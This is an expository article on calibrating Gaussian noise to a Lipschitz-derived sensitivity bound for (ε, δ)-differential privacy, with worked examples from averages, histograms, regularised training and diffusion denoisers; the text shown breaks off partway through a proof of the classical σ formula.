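# Calibrating Gaussian noise to a Lipschitz sensitivity bound for (ε, δ)-differential privacy

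## Neighbouring inputs, ε and δ, and why noise is added

Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of privacy for computations on personal data. When a hospital, census office or company publishes a result from such data, such as a count, an average or the output of a neural network, the definition limits how much the result can reveal about any one person. The usual way to stay within the limit is to add random noise before publication. The amount of noise depends on how much the result could change if one person's data changed. A Lipschitz constant, which limits the distance between a function's outputs relative to the distance between its inputs, often supplies a bound on that change. Adding Gaussian noise in proportion to the bound then gives a guarantee that has two parameters, ε and δ, and applies to specified pairs of inputs.

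Exact answers to questions about large groups can reveal one person's data. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2013) imagine an outsider who knows that a certain Mr. X is in a medical database. The outsider asks how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. The difference between the answers reveals whether Mr. X has the trait. Refusing to answer such pairs doesn't help much, because a refusal can itself be revealing and, with a rich enough query language, there may be no algorithm that recognises every dangerous pair. Adding random noise of a few units to each answer does help, because a difference of one is then only weak evidence about Mr. X.

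People can still learn things about Mr. X. A study showing that smoking causes cancer may raise a smoker's insurance premium, but it would do so whether or not the study included his record, and Dwork and Roth do not count that as a leak. The guarantee covers only the additional risk of a secret coming out, which is how *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) explains the word "differential".

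### Which inputs count as neighbours

A deterministic function f always returns the same output for the same input. A mechanism M is a randomised procedure, so each input x gives a probability distribution over outputs. Adding noise to f gives the mechanism M(x) = f(x) + noise. Privacy is then measured by comparing the distributions for different inputs. If two inputs give nearly the same distribution, someone who sees a single output cannot tell with much confidence which input produced it.

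Neighbouring inputs are the pairs of inputs that the guarantee must make hard to tell apart. The choice of which pairs count as neighbours matters as much as the choice of ε. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) officially calls this choice the "unit of privacy" in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

NIST calls differential privacy *unbounded* when neighbouring datasets differ by the addition or removal of one person's data, and *bounded* when they differ by a change to one person's data. In the bounded case, both datasets have the same size, so a mechanism may publish that size exactly. The two definitions can require different amounts of noise. In a histogram, removing a person lowers one count by one, while replacing a person can lower one count and raise another.

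Protecting one record is also different from protecting one person, who may have many records. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), the draft that preceded the NIST publication, describes a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. If a record is a single sale, the guarantee hides whether any one sale is in the data, but not whether that customer bought fewer than 30 lattes or more than 200.

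In the local model, the input is one person's data rather than a dataset. That person (or her phone) runs the mechanism before anyone else sees anything, and any two inputs she might have are neighbours. Nobody needs to trust a curator, but the results are less accurate. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, compares two ways of estimating what fraction of n people have some trait. When every person randomises her own answer, the error is of the order of 1/(ε√n); when a trusted curator adds noise once to the true fraction, it is of the order of 1/(εn). For 10,000 people and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the error is ten percentage points in the local model and a tenth of a point with a curator.

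### The inequality

A mechanism M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all neighbouring inputs x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here ε is at least 0 and δ lies between 0 and 1. The inequality must also hold with x and x′ swapped. The probability comes only from the mechanism's random choices, not from the data, so the guarantee needs no assumption about what an adversary already knows.

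When δ = 0, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy, and no output can be more than e^ε times as likely under one input as under its neighbour. This factor is about 1.11 for ε = 0.1, 2.72 for ε = 1, and roughly 22,000 for ε = 10. Near and Darais treat ε ≤ 1 as a conservative setting that protects well in most cases. They add that many deployments have used higher values, up to about 20, and that values near the top of that range do not always give meaningful protection.

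*Lowering the cost of anonymization* gives the example of a survey that asks a sensitive yes-or-no question. With probability ½ the respondent answers truthfully, and otherwise she answers at random. She therefore says "yes" with probability 0.75 if the truth is yes and 0.25 if it is no. These probabilities differ by a factor of 3, so the procedure satisfies the definition with ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and δ = 0. An interviewer who initially thought "yes" and "no" equally likely can become at most 75% sure of the truth after hearing her answer. If the interviewer initially gave "yes" a 1% chance, her answer can raise that to about 3%.

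A stricter ε of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 allows only a factor of 2. In the same survey, the answer "yes" has probability 0.75 under one truth and 0.25 under the other. Twice 0.25 is 0.5, so the inequality fails by 0.25, and δ = 0.25 is the smallest value that makes it hold.

The probability of an output that breaks the ε bound can be larger than δ. In the survey, when the truth is yes, the answer "yes" breaks the factor of 2, and it comes up with probability 0.75, three times δ. Vadhan calls δ an upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure, and Wu (2021), in *Approximate Differential Privacy*, speaks of a "total privacy failure". *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), a paper about the 2020 US census, warns that δ is often misinterpreted.

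The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of how much likelier it is under x than under x′. If the privacy loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ for all neighbours, the mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy. *Privacy Basics II* (Brown and Liu, 2026) proves this by splitting the outputs into good ones, where the factor e^ε holds, and bad ones, whose total probability is at most δ. The converse does not hold in general, so a mechanism can satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy even if its privacy loss exceeds ε with probability greater than δ. Vadhan does give a precise sense to "ε-differential privacy with probability at least 1 − δ": one can set aside probability δ under each input so that what remains obeys the factor e^ε. In the survey, setting aside 0.25 from the 0.75 leaves 0.5 against 0.25, a factor of 2.

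In the worst case, though, δ allows a mechanism to publish each person's full record, independently with probability δ, even when ε = 0. With a million people and δ = 10⁻⁵, such a mechanism publishes ten records on average. This is why δ should be far below 1/n, where n is the number of people in the data.

Vadhan shows why the definition cannot drop ε and rely on a small δ alone. Suppose ε = 0. If δ is at most 1/(2n), replacing all n records one after another shifts the probability of any set of outputs by at most ½, so at least half the time the answer has nothing to do with the data. If δ is any larger, a mechanism that publishes a random person's record half the time satisfies the definition. The multiplicative factor e^ε allows useful answers while δ stays tiny.

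It also matters that the inequality must hold for every set S, not just for each single output. Vadhan describes a mechanism that publishes the entire dataset together with a random whole number between 1 and 1/δ (rounded up). Each single output has probability at most δ, so it satisfies the inequality. The set of all those outputs has probability 1 and violates it.

Converting a guarantee from one neighbour relation to another weakens it. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so applying the add-or-remove inequality twice gives a guarantee for replacement, with 2ε in place of ε and (1 + e^ε)δ in place of δ. Comparing two published values of ε therefore requires knowing which neighbour relation each one uses.

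### Why a deterministic function fails

Suppose a deterministic f gives different outputs on two neighbours x and x′. Let S contain only f(x). Then the probability that the output is in S is 1 under x and 0 under x′, and the inequality becomes 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ. However large ε is, this holds only for δ = 1, and every mechanism satisfies the definition when δ = 1.

The only exception is an f that gives equal outputs on all neighbours. But a chain of neighbours links any dataset to any other (of the same size, if neighbours differ by replacement), and in the local model all inputs are neighbours. Such an f is therefore constant, and its output gives no information about the data. Rounding, compressing or encoding the output doesn't change this as long as the whole procedure stays deterministic.

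Any computation on the mechanism's output preserves the privacy guarantee, provided it does not use the private data again. This property is called post-processing. Let g be a deterministic function of the output. The event that g(M(x)) lands in a set T is the same as the event that M(x) lands in the set of outputs that g maps into T. That set is one of the sets S for which the inequality already holds, so g(M(x)) satisfies it with the same ε and δ. If g is random, the argument works for each outcome of its coin tosses and therefore for their average. An analyst can thus round a negative noisy count up to zero, or pass a noisy vector through further layers of a neural network, without weakening the guarantee.

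### Gaussian noise and its measuring tools

Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ has the density

p(z) = exp(−z²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)).

The cumulative distribution function Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most t. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 and Φ(−2) ≈ 0.023. By symmetry, Φ(−t) = 1 − Φ(t). Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ is at most a with probability Φ(a/σ).

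When the output is a vector with k coordinates, the mechanism adds independent Gaussian noise to each coordinate. The Euclidean norm ‖v‖ is the square root of the sum of a vector's squared coordinates, so (3, 4) has norm 5. The joint density of the noise depends only on this norm, so the noise has the same distribution in every direction. Wu uses the resulting fact that the noise along any fixed direction is a one-dimensional Gaussian with the same σ. We can therefore compare the distributions around f(x) and f(x′) along the line joining the two points, using only the distance ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖.

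### Two papers from 2006, and two kinds of noise

People had been adding noise to statistics for decades without a principled rule for how much. In 2006 Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, gave one. Earlier work had dealt with noisy sums. They took general functions and scaled the noise to the function's sensitivity, the most that a change in one entry can move the output. Their definition, which they called ε-indistinguishability, had no δ, and their noise came from the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−|z|/b) for a scale b. (They give its standard deviation as b. The correct value is √2·b, as in Vadhan.)

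In *Our Data, Ourselves*, Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2006) wanted to remove the need for a trusted administrator by having the participants generate the noise jointly. They also added δ to the inequality. The first strong results on noisy answers had already used Gaussian noise, under a slightly different definition of privacy. Adding δ let Dwork and colleagues restate those results in terms of ε and δ, and they proved the guarantee for Gaussian noise on sums.

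The reason Gaussian noise needs δ shows up in the simplest possible case. Let a count be 0 under x and 1 under x′. With Laplace noise of scale b, the privacy loss at an output y is (|y − 1| − |y|)/b. That never exceeds 1/b, however extreme y is, so b = 1/ε gives pure differential privacy. With Gaussian noise the privacy loss is (1 − 2y)/(2σ²), a straight line in y with no upper limit. For b = 2 and σ = 2:

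| Output y | Probability of a Gaussian output this low, under x | Privacy loss, Laplace | Privacy loss, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| −4 | 0.023 | 0.5 | 1.125 |
| −10 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.5 | 2.625 |
| −20 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.5 | 5.125 |

The Gaussian loss exceeds ε = 1 when y falls below −3.5, which happens with probability Φ(−1.75) ≈ 0.040. The inequality with δ = 0 is false on that set of outputs. A larger σ makes such outputs rarer but never impossible, so no finite amount of Gaussian noise gives pure differential privacy. By Brown and Liu's result, σ = 2 satisfies the definition with ε = 1 and δ = 0.041. This δ is larger than necessary and far too large for practical use.

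This failure is milder than publishing records at random, because the privacy loss from Gaussian noise is always finite and larger losses rapidly become less likely. Near and Darais advise against (ε, δ)-differential privacy where possible, because the definition alone would allow records to be published at random. They prefer variants such as Rényi differential privacy, which also admit Gaussian noise but rule out catastrophic failure, and they use ε and δ as a common format for comparing guarantees.

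For a single count, Laplace noise is more accurate, as Near and Darais point out. Allowing a nonzero δ to use Gaussian noise is worthwhile when the output has many coordinates. The standard Laplace method scales the noise to the sum of the absolute changes across coordinates, while the Gaussian method scales it to their Euclidean norm. If one person can change each of 10,000 coordinates by 1, the sum is 10,000 and the norm is 100. Wu cautions that the gain comes from relaxing the privacy definition rather than from the Gaussian distribution itself, since Laplace noise of similar size would also suffice once δ is above 0. Gaussian noise is easier to analyse, however, because the analysis depends on f only through the largest Euclidean distance between its outputs on neighbouring inputs.

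## Sensitivity as a Lipschitz constant

The L2 sensitivity of a function f, written Δ, is the largest Euclidean distance between its outputs on two neighbouring inputs:

Δ = max ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ over all neighbouring x and x′.

If the distances approach a limit without reaching it, Δ is that limit, and if they have no upper bound, Δ is infinite. "L2" refers to the Euclidean norm, while the L1 sensitivity of Dwork and colleagues uses the sum of the absolute changes.

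The maximum is over every possible pair of neighbouring datasets, so a hospital can't find Δ by deleting its own patients one at a time and measuring how much the result changes. Another possible dataset may contain a far more influential patient. The hospital needs a proven upper bound on Δ, and a Lipschitz constant is often the easiest way to get one.

Let d be a distance between inputs. The Lipschitz constant L of f is the smallest number such that

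‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · d(x, x′) for all inputs x and x′.

The function 3x on the real line has L = 3. The function x² has L = 2 on the interval from −1 to 1, since |x² − y²| = |x + y|·|x − y|, but it has no finite L on the whole line. The square root has no finite L even on the interval from 0 to 1, because it is infinitely steep at 0, although its outputs on that interval are never more than 1 apart. *Bunched Fuzz* (wunder, Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a programming language that tracks sensitivities automatically, allows L to be infinite so that every function has a constant, but an infinite L does not limit how far apart the outputs can be.

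Sensitivity and the Lipschitz constant both bound how far a function's outputs can move. Sensitivity is the largest change in output between neighbouring datasets, regardless of the distance between them. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input distance over all pairs of distinct datasets. The two are equal for one particular choice of distance function.

### Changing one record at a time

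The domain is the set of all allowed datasets. Let d(D, D′) be the smallest number of steps from dataset D to dataset D′, where each step moves between neighbouring datasets in the domain. If each step replaces one record, and every combination of records is allowed, d(D, D′) is the number of records in which D and D′ differ. Raskhodnikova and Smith (2015), in *Efficient Lipschitz Extensions for High-Dimensional Graph Statistics and Node Private Degree Distributions*, state that the sensitivity of f is its Lipschitz constant for this kind of distance. They use the L1 norm on outputs, but the proof is the same for the Euclidean norm.

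Two different neighbours D and D′ are one step apart, so the Lipschitz inequality becomes ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖ ≤ L. This holds for every pair of neighbours, so Δ ≤ L.

For the reverse inequality, take any D and D′ that are k steps apart, and let D₀, D₁, …, D_k be the datasets along a shortest route, with D₀ = D and D_k = D′. The straight-line distance between two outputs is at most the length of any detour, so

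‖f(D) − f(D′)‖ ≤ ‖f(D₀) − f(D₁)‖ + … + ‖f(D_{k−1}) − f(D_k)‖ ≤ k · Δ = Δ · d(D, D′).

If no route exists, the distance is infinite and the Lipschitz inequality holds trivially. So Δ satisfies the inequality for every pair. Since L is the smallest number that does, L ≤ Δ. Together with L ≥ Δ, this gives L = Δ.

The argument uses the value of f at every dataset along the route. If one of them lies outside the domain, f may not be defined there, and Δ doesn't limit the steps to and from it. For example, if datasets consist of two bits that must be equal, the domain contains only 00 and 11. These differ in two records, so the domain contains no neighbours. The function that returns the first bit therefore has Δ = 0, but its outputs on 00 and 11 differ by 1, so its Lipschitz constant with respect to the number of differing bits is ½.

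Guerra-Balboa, Miranda-Pascual and colleagues (2023), in *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions*, give a version of this that could happen by accident. Let the domain be all datasets with exactly N records, and let neighbours differ by the addition or removal of one record. Either change produces a dataset outside the domain, so again no neighbours exist. A mechanism that publishes the whole dataset then satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0, despite providing no privacy, because there are no neighbouring pairs to compare. For datasets of fixed size, the sensible neighbour relation is replacement of one record.

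With addition and removal, the problem does not arise if deleting records from a dataset in the domain always gives another dataset in the domain. One can then go from D to D′ by first deleting the records that D′ lacks and then adding the ones that D lacks. Every intermediate dataset can be obtained by deleting records from D or D′, so it is also in the domain.

Sensitivity also depends on the domain because, as *Differential Privacy for Relational Algebra* (2012) points out, the maximum is taken over fewer pairs of inputs when the domain is smaller. Raskhodnikova and Smith study networks of people in which neighbours differ by one person and all of that person's connections. If nobody may have more than D connections, one person belongs to at most D(D − 1)/2 triangles of mutual friends, which is 45 for D = 10. Without a limit, someone who befriends 999 people who are all friends with each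 other creates 498,501 triangles. Noise scaled to 45 protects people only if every possible input respects the limit of ten. Raskhodnikova and Smith remove this requirement by extending the function from the restricted domain to all networks, a technique for functions with no usable Lipschitz constant.

### The bound Δ ≤ L·r

Taking d to be the number of changed records gives the sensitivity exactly, but it only restates the problem. Lipschitz constants become useful when the inputs are vectors and d is another distance, usually Euclidean, for which calculus gives a bound on L. Bounding the sensitivity then also requires the neighbour radius r, which is the largest distance d(x, x′) between two neighbouring inputs.

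The proof takes one line. For any neighbours x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · d(x, x′) ≤ L · r.

The right-hand side is the same for all neighbours, so it also bounds the maximum of the left-hand side, giving Δ ≤ L·r. The inequality still holds if L and r are replaced by upper bounds. Overestimating them reduces accuracy by adding more noise than necessary, but underestimating them invalidates the guarantee.

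Both factors have to be finite. The function f(x) = x on the real line has Lipschitz constant 1. But if any two real numbers count as neighbours, neighbours can be arbitrarily far apart, so r is infinite, and so is the sensitivity, as Guerra-Balboa and colleagues note. No finite amount of noise can then hide the difference between 0 and every larger number at once.

They then replace the identity with the function 1/(1 + eˣ), whose values lie between 0 and 1, so its sensitivity is 1. Its steepest slope is ¼, so L = ¼, but r is still infinite, and therefore so is L·r. An infinite r makes the Lipschitz bound useless, but it doesn't show that the function is unsuitable.

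### An average over 1,000 records

Consider a dataset of 1,000 records, each a vector of norm at most 1, which is to say a point in the unit ball. A fixed map g with Lipschitz constant 2 turns each record into another vector, and a curator releases the average

f(D) = (g(x₁) + … + g(x₁₀₀₀)) / 1,000.

Neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one record. If x_j becomes x_j′, the other 999 terms cancel, and

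‖f(D) − f(D′)‖ = ‖g(x_j) − g(x_j′)‖ / 1,000 ≤ 2 · ‖x_j − x_j′‖ / 1,000 ≤ 2 · 2 / 1,000 = 0.004.

The first 2 in the product is the Lipschitz constant of g. The second 2 is the diameter of the unit ball, because the old and new records may lie at opposite ends of it. It is easy to use the radius 1 by mistake, which would halve the noise. For g(x) = 2x the output can move by 0.004, so no smaller bound covers every g with L = 2.

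To see this as an instance of Δ ≤ L·r, define the distance between two datasets as the sum of the distances between corresponding records. The average then has Lipschitz constant 2/1,000 = 0.002, and r = 2. The same release gets a much looser bound if we instead use the Euclidean norm of all the records stacked into one long vector, which might seem more natural. The neighbour radius is still 2, but moving all 1,000 records in the same direction now counts as a much shorter distance, so the best Lipschitz constant that holds for every such g rises to 2/√1,000 ≈ 0.063. The product L·r is then 0.126, about 32 times the true sensitivity.

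The value 0.004 also depends on the dataset's size being fixed and public. If neighbouring datasets instead differ by the addition or removal of one record, and the average is taken over the actual number of records, removing one record from n moves the average by at most 4/n. This is 0.004 for n = 1,000 but 2 for n = 2, so the sensitivity bound is 2 if the domain includes datasets of every size from one record upwards.

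Every possible record must lie in the unit ball, including those not in the present dataset. Replacing a record of norm 10 with one at the opposite edge of the ball would move the average by 0.022. A curator who cannot rule out records outside the ball must scale them down to norm 1 before applying g.

A limit on the outputs can give a smaller sensitivity bound than a Lipschitz constant. If g never returns a vector of norm greater than C, replacing one record moves the average by at most 2C/1,000, regardless of g's Lipschitz constant. For C = 1 this bound is 0.002, half of the Lipschitz bound. Both bounds are valid, so the curator may use the smaller.

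In the local model, each person releases a noisy version of her own g(x). Any two records are neighbours, so r is the diameter of the domain, which is again 2. There is no division by 1,000, so the sensitivity bound is 2 · 2 = 4. If both models use the same noise multiplier m = σ/Δ, each person adds noise with standard deviation 4m. Averaging 1,000 independent reports reduces the standard deviation to 4m/√1,000 ≈ 0.126m, compared with 0.004m for the curator. The local average is about 32 times as noisy, which is the factor √n between Vadhan's two error rates.

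Large domains make the local model even harder. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each lies between 0 and 1, the domain's diameter is √3,072 ≈ 55. An image encoder with Lipschitz constant 1 then has a sensitivity bound of about 55. Counting only similar images as neighbours would reduce r, but the guarantee would then cover fewer differences between images.

### How loose the bound can be

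Stacking the records into one vector made the bound 32 times too large. Linear functions of a histogram show where such losses come from. Let x be the vector of the number of people in each of 100 categories, and suppose a curator releases Ax for a fixed matrix A. Neighbours differ by the addition or removal of one person. If that person belongs to category j, only the j-th count changes, by 1, so the change adds or subtracts the j-th column of A from the output. The sensitivity is therefore the largest Euclidean norm of any column of A.

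The Lipschitz constant of the same function in the Euclidean distance is the operator norm of A, the largest value of ‖Av‖/‖v‖ over all nonzero vectors v. The neighbour radius is 1, so the bound L·r equals the operator norm.

Let A be the 100-by-100 matrix of ones, which returns the total number of people 100 times. Each column has norm √100 = 10, so Δ = 10. But the vector v = (1, …, 1) has norm 10 and Av = (100, …, 100) has norm 1,000, which gives an operator norm of 100. Noise scaled to the Lipschitz bound would be ten times larger than necessary.

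The operator norm is attained by changing all 100 counts together, and no single person can do that. A better choice of distance removes the discrepancy. Write ‖v‖₁ for the sum of the absolute values of v, and a_j for the columns of A. Then

‖Av‖ ≤ |v₁|·‖a₁‖ + … + |v₁₀₀|·‖a₁₀₀‖ ≤ Δ · ‖v‖₁ ≤ Δ · √100 · ‖v‖.

The middle inequality shows that the Lipschitz constant is exactly Δ with ‖v‖₁ on the input and the Euclidean norm on the output. The last inequality, which Wunder and colleagues list among the standard relations between norms, shows that the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is at most √100 = 10 times the sensitivity here, so the matrix of ones is the worst case. For the identity matrix, which returns the histogram itself, the sensitivity and the Euclidean Lipschitz constant are both 1.

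If neighbours instead differ by replacement, one count falls by 1 and another rises by 1. The neighbour radius becomes √2, and the sensitivity becomes the largest distance between two columns. All columns of the matrix of ones are equal, so Δ = 0. Replacing a person leaves the total unchanged, so the function needs no noise, but the Lipschitz bound is 100·√2 ≈ 141.

Composing functions can also make the sensitivity bound loose. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of f followed by g is at most the product of their constants. Let f double the first coordinate of a two-dimensional vector and halve the second, and let g do the opposite. Each has Lipschitz constant 2, so the product is 4, but g undoes f, so the composition has constant 1. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives the simplest Lipschitz bounds for neural networks.

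Some of this slack disappears if g's Lipschitz constant is computed only over the outputs of f. *Differential Privacy for Relational Algebra* defines sensitivity so that the first function restricts the domain of the second. For example, squaring has no finite Lipschitz constant on the real line, but its constant is 2 if the preceding step clips every number to [−1, 1].

### Data, parameters and query points

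A trained model has several Lipschitz constants, and only some of them are relevant to the privacy of the training data. Let w(D) be the parameters that a training procedure computes from the dataset D. Let ℓ(w; z) be the loss of a model with parameters w on a record z, and let h_w(q) be that model's output on a query q, such as an image to classify.

| Lipschitz constant in | What varies | What stays fixed | What it limits |
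|---|---|---|---|
| the data | the training set D | the training procedure | how far w(D) moves per changed record |
| the parameters | w | the record z | how fast the loss changes as w changes |
| the query point | q | w | how fast the model's output changes as the query changes |

For a curator who wants to release trained parameters, the sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant of those parameters with respect to the data. In optimisation, a "Lipschitz" loss is usually one that is Lipschitz with respect to the parameters. In work on the robustness of neural networks, a "Lipschitz network" has a small Lipschitz constant with respect to the query point.

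The Lipschitz constant with respect to the query point is the right one when the query is private and the model is public. For example, a phone might pass its owner's photograph through a published network and add noise to the result. The network is then a fixed function f with the photograph as its input, so Δ ≤ L·r applies directly, where r bounds the distance between any two neighbouring photographs.

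### The sensitivity of a regularised minimiser

The constant in the parameters does not bound the sensitivity of training by itself, but it can do so with help from a regulariser, a term that penalises large parameters. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2011), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, worked this out for classifiers such as logistic regression. With a common choice of regulariser, training minimises

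J(w; D) = (ℓ(w; z₁) + … + ℓ(w; z_n))/n + (λ/2)·‖w‖²,

where λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Assume that the loss is differentiable and convex in w, and that its gradient ∇ℓ(w; z) has norm at most G for every w and every possible record z. For a differentiable loss this is the same as having a Lipschitz constant of at most G in the parameters.

The penalty gives J a minimum amount of curvature. Its gradient is λw, and the gradient of a convex function never turns back against the direction of travel, so for any two parameter vectors u and w,

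(∇J(u; D) − ∇J(w; D)) · (u − w) ≥ λ·‖u − w‖².

Now let D and D′ differ by the replacement of a record z with z′, and let w and w′ be the respective minimisers. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇J(w; D) = 0 and ∇J(w′; D′) = 0. The two objectives differ only in one loss term, and therefore

∇J(w′; D) = (∇ℓ(w′; z) − ∇ℓ(w′; z′))/n.

This has norm at most 2G/n. Put u = w′ in the curvature inequality. Since a product of two vectors is at most the product of their norms, the left-hand side is at most (2G/n)·‖w′ − w‖, and hence

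λ·‖w′ − w‖² ≤ (2G/n)·‖w′ − w‖.

If w′ ≠ w, dividing by λ·‖w′ − w‖ gives ‖w′ − w‖ ≤ 2G/(nλ). The bound holds trivially if w′ = w, so the sensitivity of the minimiser is at most 2G/(nλ).

Chaudhuri and colleagues prove the case G = 1 for any differentiable regulariser with the same minimum curvature. They assume that records lie in the unit ball and that the slope of the loss is at most 1, which holds for logistic regression. They add noise designed for pure differential privacy, but their bound on the minimiser is in the Euclidean norm, so it can also be used to calibrate Gaussian noise.

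With G = 1, n = 1,000 and λ = 0.1, the sensitivity is at most 0.02. Weakening the penalty to λ = 0.01 raises the bound to 0.2, and the bound goes to infinity as λ goes to zero. No smaller bound holds in general, because for the linear loss ℓ(w; z) = −w·z with records in the unit ball, the minimiser is the average record divided by λ, and replacing a record of norm 1 by its negative moves the minimiser by exactly 2/(nλ). A strong penalty therefore reduces the noise, but it also pulls the parameters towards zero regardless of the data.

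The hinge loss of support vector machines has a kink, so it is not differentiable, and Chaudhuri and colleagues replace it with a smoothed version. *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (2015) removes the differentiability conditions and shows that adding noise to the minimiser works generally for convex Lipschitz losses on bounded problems.

The bounded gradient is a stronger assumption. For linear regression with a squared loss, the gradient grows with the prediction error, so no finite G exists unless the parameters and the data are bounded. *Quadratic Objective Perturbation* (Cortild and Cartis, 2026) calls the assumption unrealistic in modern machine learning. Its method adds a random quadratic term to the objective before minimising it. The method requires the gradients for different records to be close together at a single public reference point and to change at a limited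 rate elsewhere, but it does not require a bound on all gradients. The loss must still be convex, which excludes the usual ways of training neural networks.

The proof also assumes the exact minimiser, but software stops when it is close enough. If the objective at the computed point exceeds its minimum by at most τ, that point lies within √(2τ/λ) of the true minimiser because of the objective's curvature. This error can occur for both neighbours, so the sensitivity bound becomes 2G/(nλ) + 2·√(2τ/λ). With the figures above and λ = 0.1, a τ of one millionth raises the bound from 0.02 to about 0.029. Cortild and Cartis add separate Gaussian noise to cover this kind of error in their method.

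### A smooth denoiser that reveals its training data

The constant in the query point invites a tempting shortcut. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and cleaning it up over many steps. At each step a neural network, the denoiser, receives the current noisy image and estimates the clean one, and many samplers then add some fresh Gaussian noise. Since the noise is there anyway, one might hope to count each step as a differentially private release about the training data. That requires a bound on

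‖h_{w(D)}(q) − h_{w(D′)}(q)‖,

the distance between the outputs of two denoisers, trained on neighbouring datasets, for the same noisy image q. Researchers know how to build networks with Lipschitz constant 1. Does such a network have the necessary bound?

Cheng, Kim and Park (2026), in *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers*, try this in an appendix and reject it. Abbreviate the two denoisers to h and h′. The Lipschitz property compares outputs of one network at two queries, so the argument has to bring in another query q′:

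‖h(q) − h′(q)‖ ≤ ‖h(q) − h(q′)‖ + ‖h(q′) − h′(q)‖ ≤ ‖q − q′‖ + ‖h(q′) − h′(q)‖.

If all inputs have norm at most B, the term ‖q − q′‖ can be as large as 2B. Cheng and colleagues conclude that even if the remaining term were tiny, the noise would have to be on the scale of the whole input domain, which would destroy the image.

The remaining term is the bigger problem, because nothing in the argument bounds it. If we choose q′ = q, the term ‖q − q′‖ vanishes and leaves the quantity that the argument set out to bound. No argument based only on smoothness in q can succeed. For example, a "denoiser" could ignore its query and always return the first training image. Its Lipschitz constant in q would be 0, the best possible value, yet it would reveal a training image in full. Smoothness in q limits how a trained network's output varies with the query, but it does not limit what the network retains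 from its training data.

A valid bound would have to follow the route from the data to the output through the parameters. If the output for a fixed query has Lipschitz constant K in the parameters, then

‖h_{w(D)}(q) − h_{w(D′)}(q)‖ ≤ K · ‖w(D) − w(D′)‖,

and the sensitivity of training bounds the last factor. For a regularised convex problem that factor is at most 2G/(nλ). Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the proof for the minimiser does not apply to them, and Cheng and colleagues describe the sensitivity of a trained denoiser to one training example as intractable.

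Cheng and colleagues avoid the difficulty by not training a denoiser on the private data. Instead, they compute an average over the training images, weighting each by how likely it is to have produced the current noisy image, and limit the norm of every term to C. One person can then move the average by at most 2C/|D|, where |D| is the number of images, for the same reason as in the average over 1,000 records. A small sensitivity at each step doesn't make the whole procedure private, because the privacy loss adds up over the steps. Generating a single recognisable picture requires an ε of about 200 if every step uses every training image. They reduce this ε by using a small random part of the data and by leaving the last steps to a denoiser trained on public images.

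The same problem arises in the average over 1,000 records. The bound of 0.004 assumes that g is a fixed map, chosen without looking at the data. Suppose instead that g was trained on those same records and came out as g(x) = 2x + x₁, where x₁ is the first record. For any given dataset, g still has Lipschitz constant 2. But replacing x₁ now changes all 1,000 terms of the average, so the output can move by 2.004, which is 501 times the bound.

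## The classical formula for the standard deviation, and its proof

A curator who has a bound Δ on the sensitivity can turn it into an amount of noise with a single formula, which Dwork and Roth prove in Appendix A of their book. Take any ε and δ between 0 and 1, and add independent Gaussian noise to each coordinate of f(x), with the same standard deviation σ throughout. If

σ ≥ Δ·√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

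the result satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

The average over 1,000 records had a sensitivity bound of 0.004. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise multiplier is √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε = √(2 ln 125,000)/0.5 ≈ 4.845/0.5 = 9.69. The curator therefore adds noise with σ = 9.69 · 0.004 ≈ 0.0388 to each coordinate.

The exact value of the constant 1.25 matters little because it is inside a logarithm under a square root. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* that the 2006 paper that introduced δ used 2 instead, which would make the multiplier in the example 9.88.

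### From many dimensions to one

Fix two neighbours x and x′, and let D = ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖. If D = 0, the two output distributions are identical and there is nothing to prove, so suppose D > 0.

We rotate the coordinate axes so that the first axis runs along the line from f(x′) to f(x). The noise has the same distribution in every direction, so the rotation doesn't change its distribution. f(x) and f(x′) then differ only in the first coordinate, by D. The remaining coordinates of the output have the same distribution under both inputs and are independent of the first, so they carry no information about which input produced the output, and we only need to analyze the first coordinate.

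This step uses two of the theorem's premises. The noise must be independent with equal σ in all coordinates, or the rotation would change its distribution. The distance must be Euclidean, because a rotation preserves Euclidean distances but not, for example, the sum of the absolute changes. *Beating Randomized Response on Incoherent Matrices* (2011) already has the rotation argument and the constant 1.25, but its formula omits the 2 under the root.

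### The distribution of the privacy loss

To find the privacy loss, suppose the true input is x, so that the first coordinate of the output is that of f(x) plus noise z. The output then lies at distance |z| from f(x) and |z + D| from f(x′) along this axis. Putting both into the Gaussian density and taking the logarithm of the ratio gives

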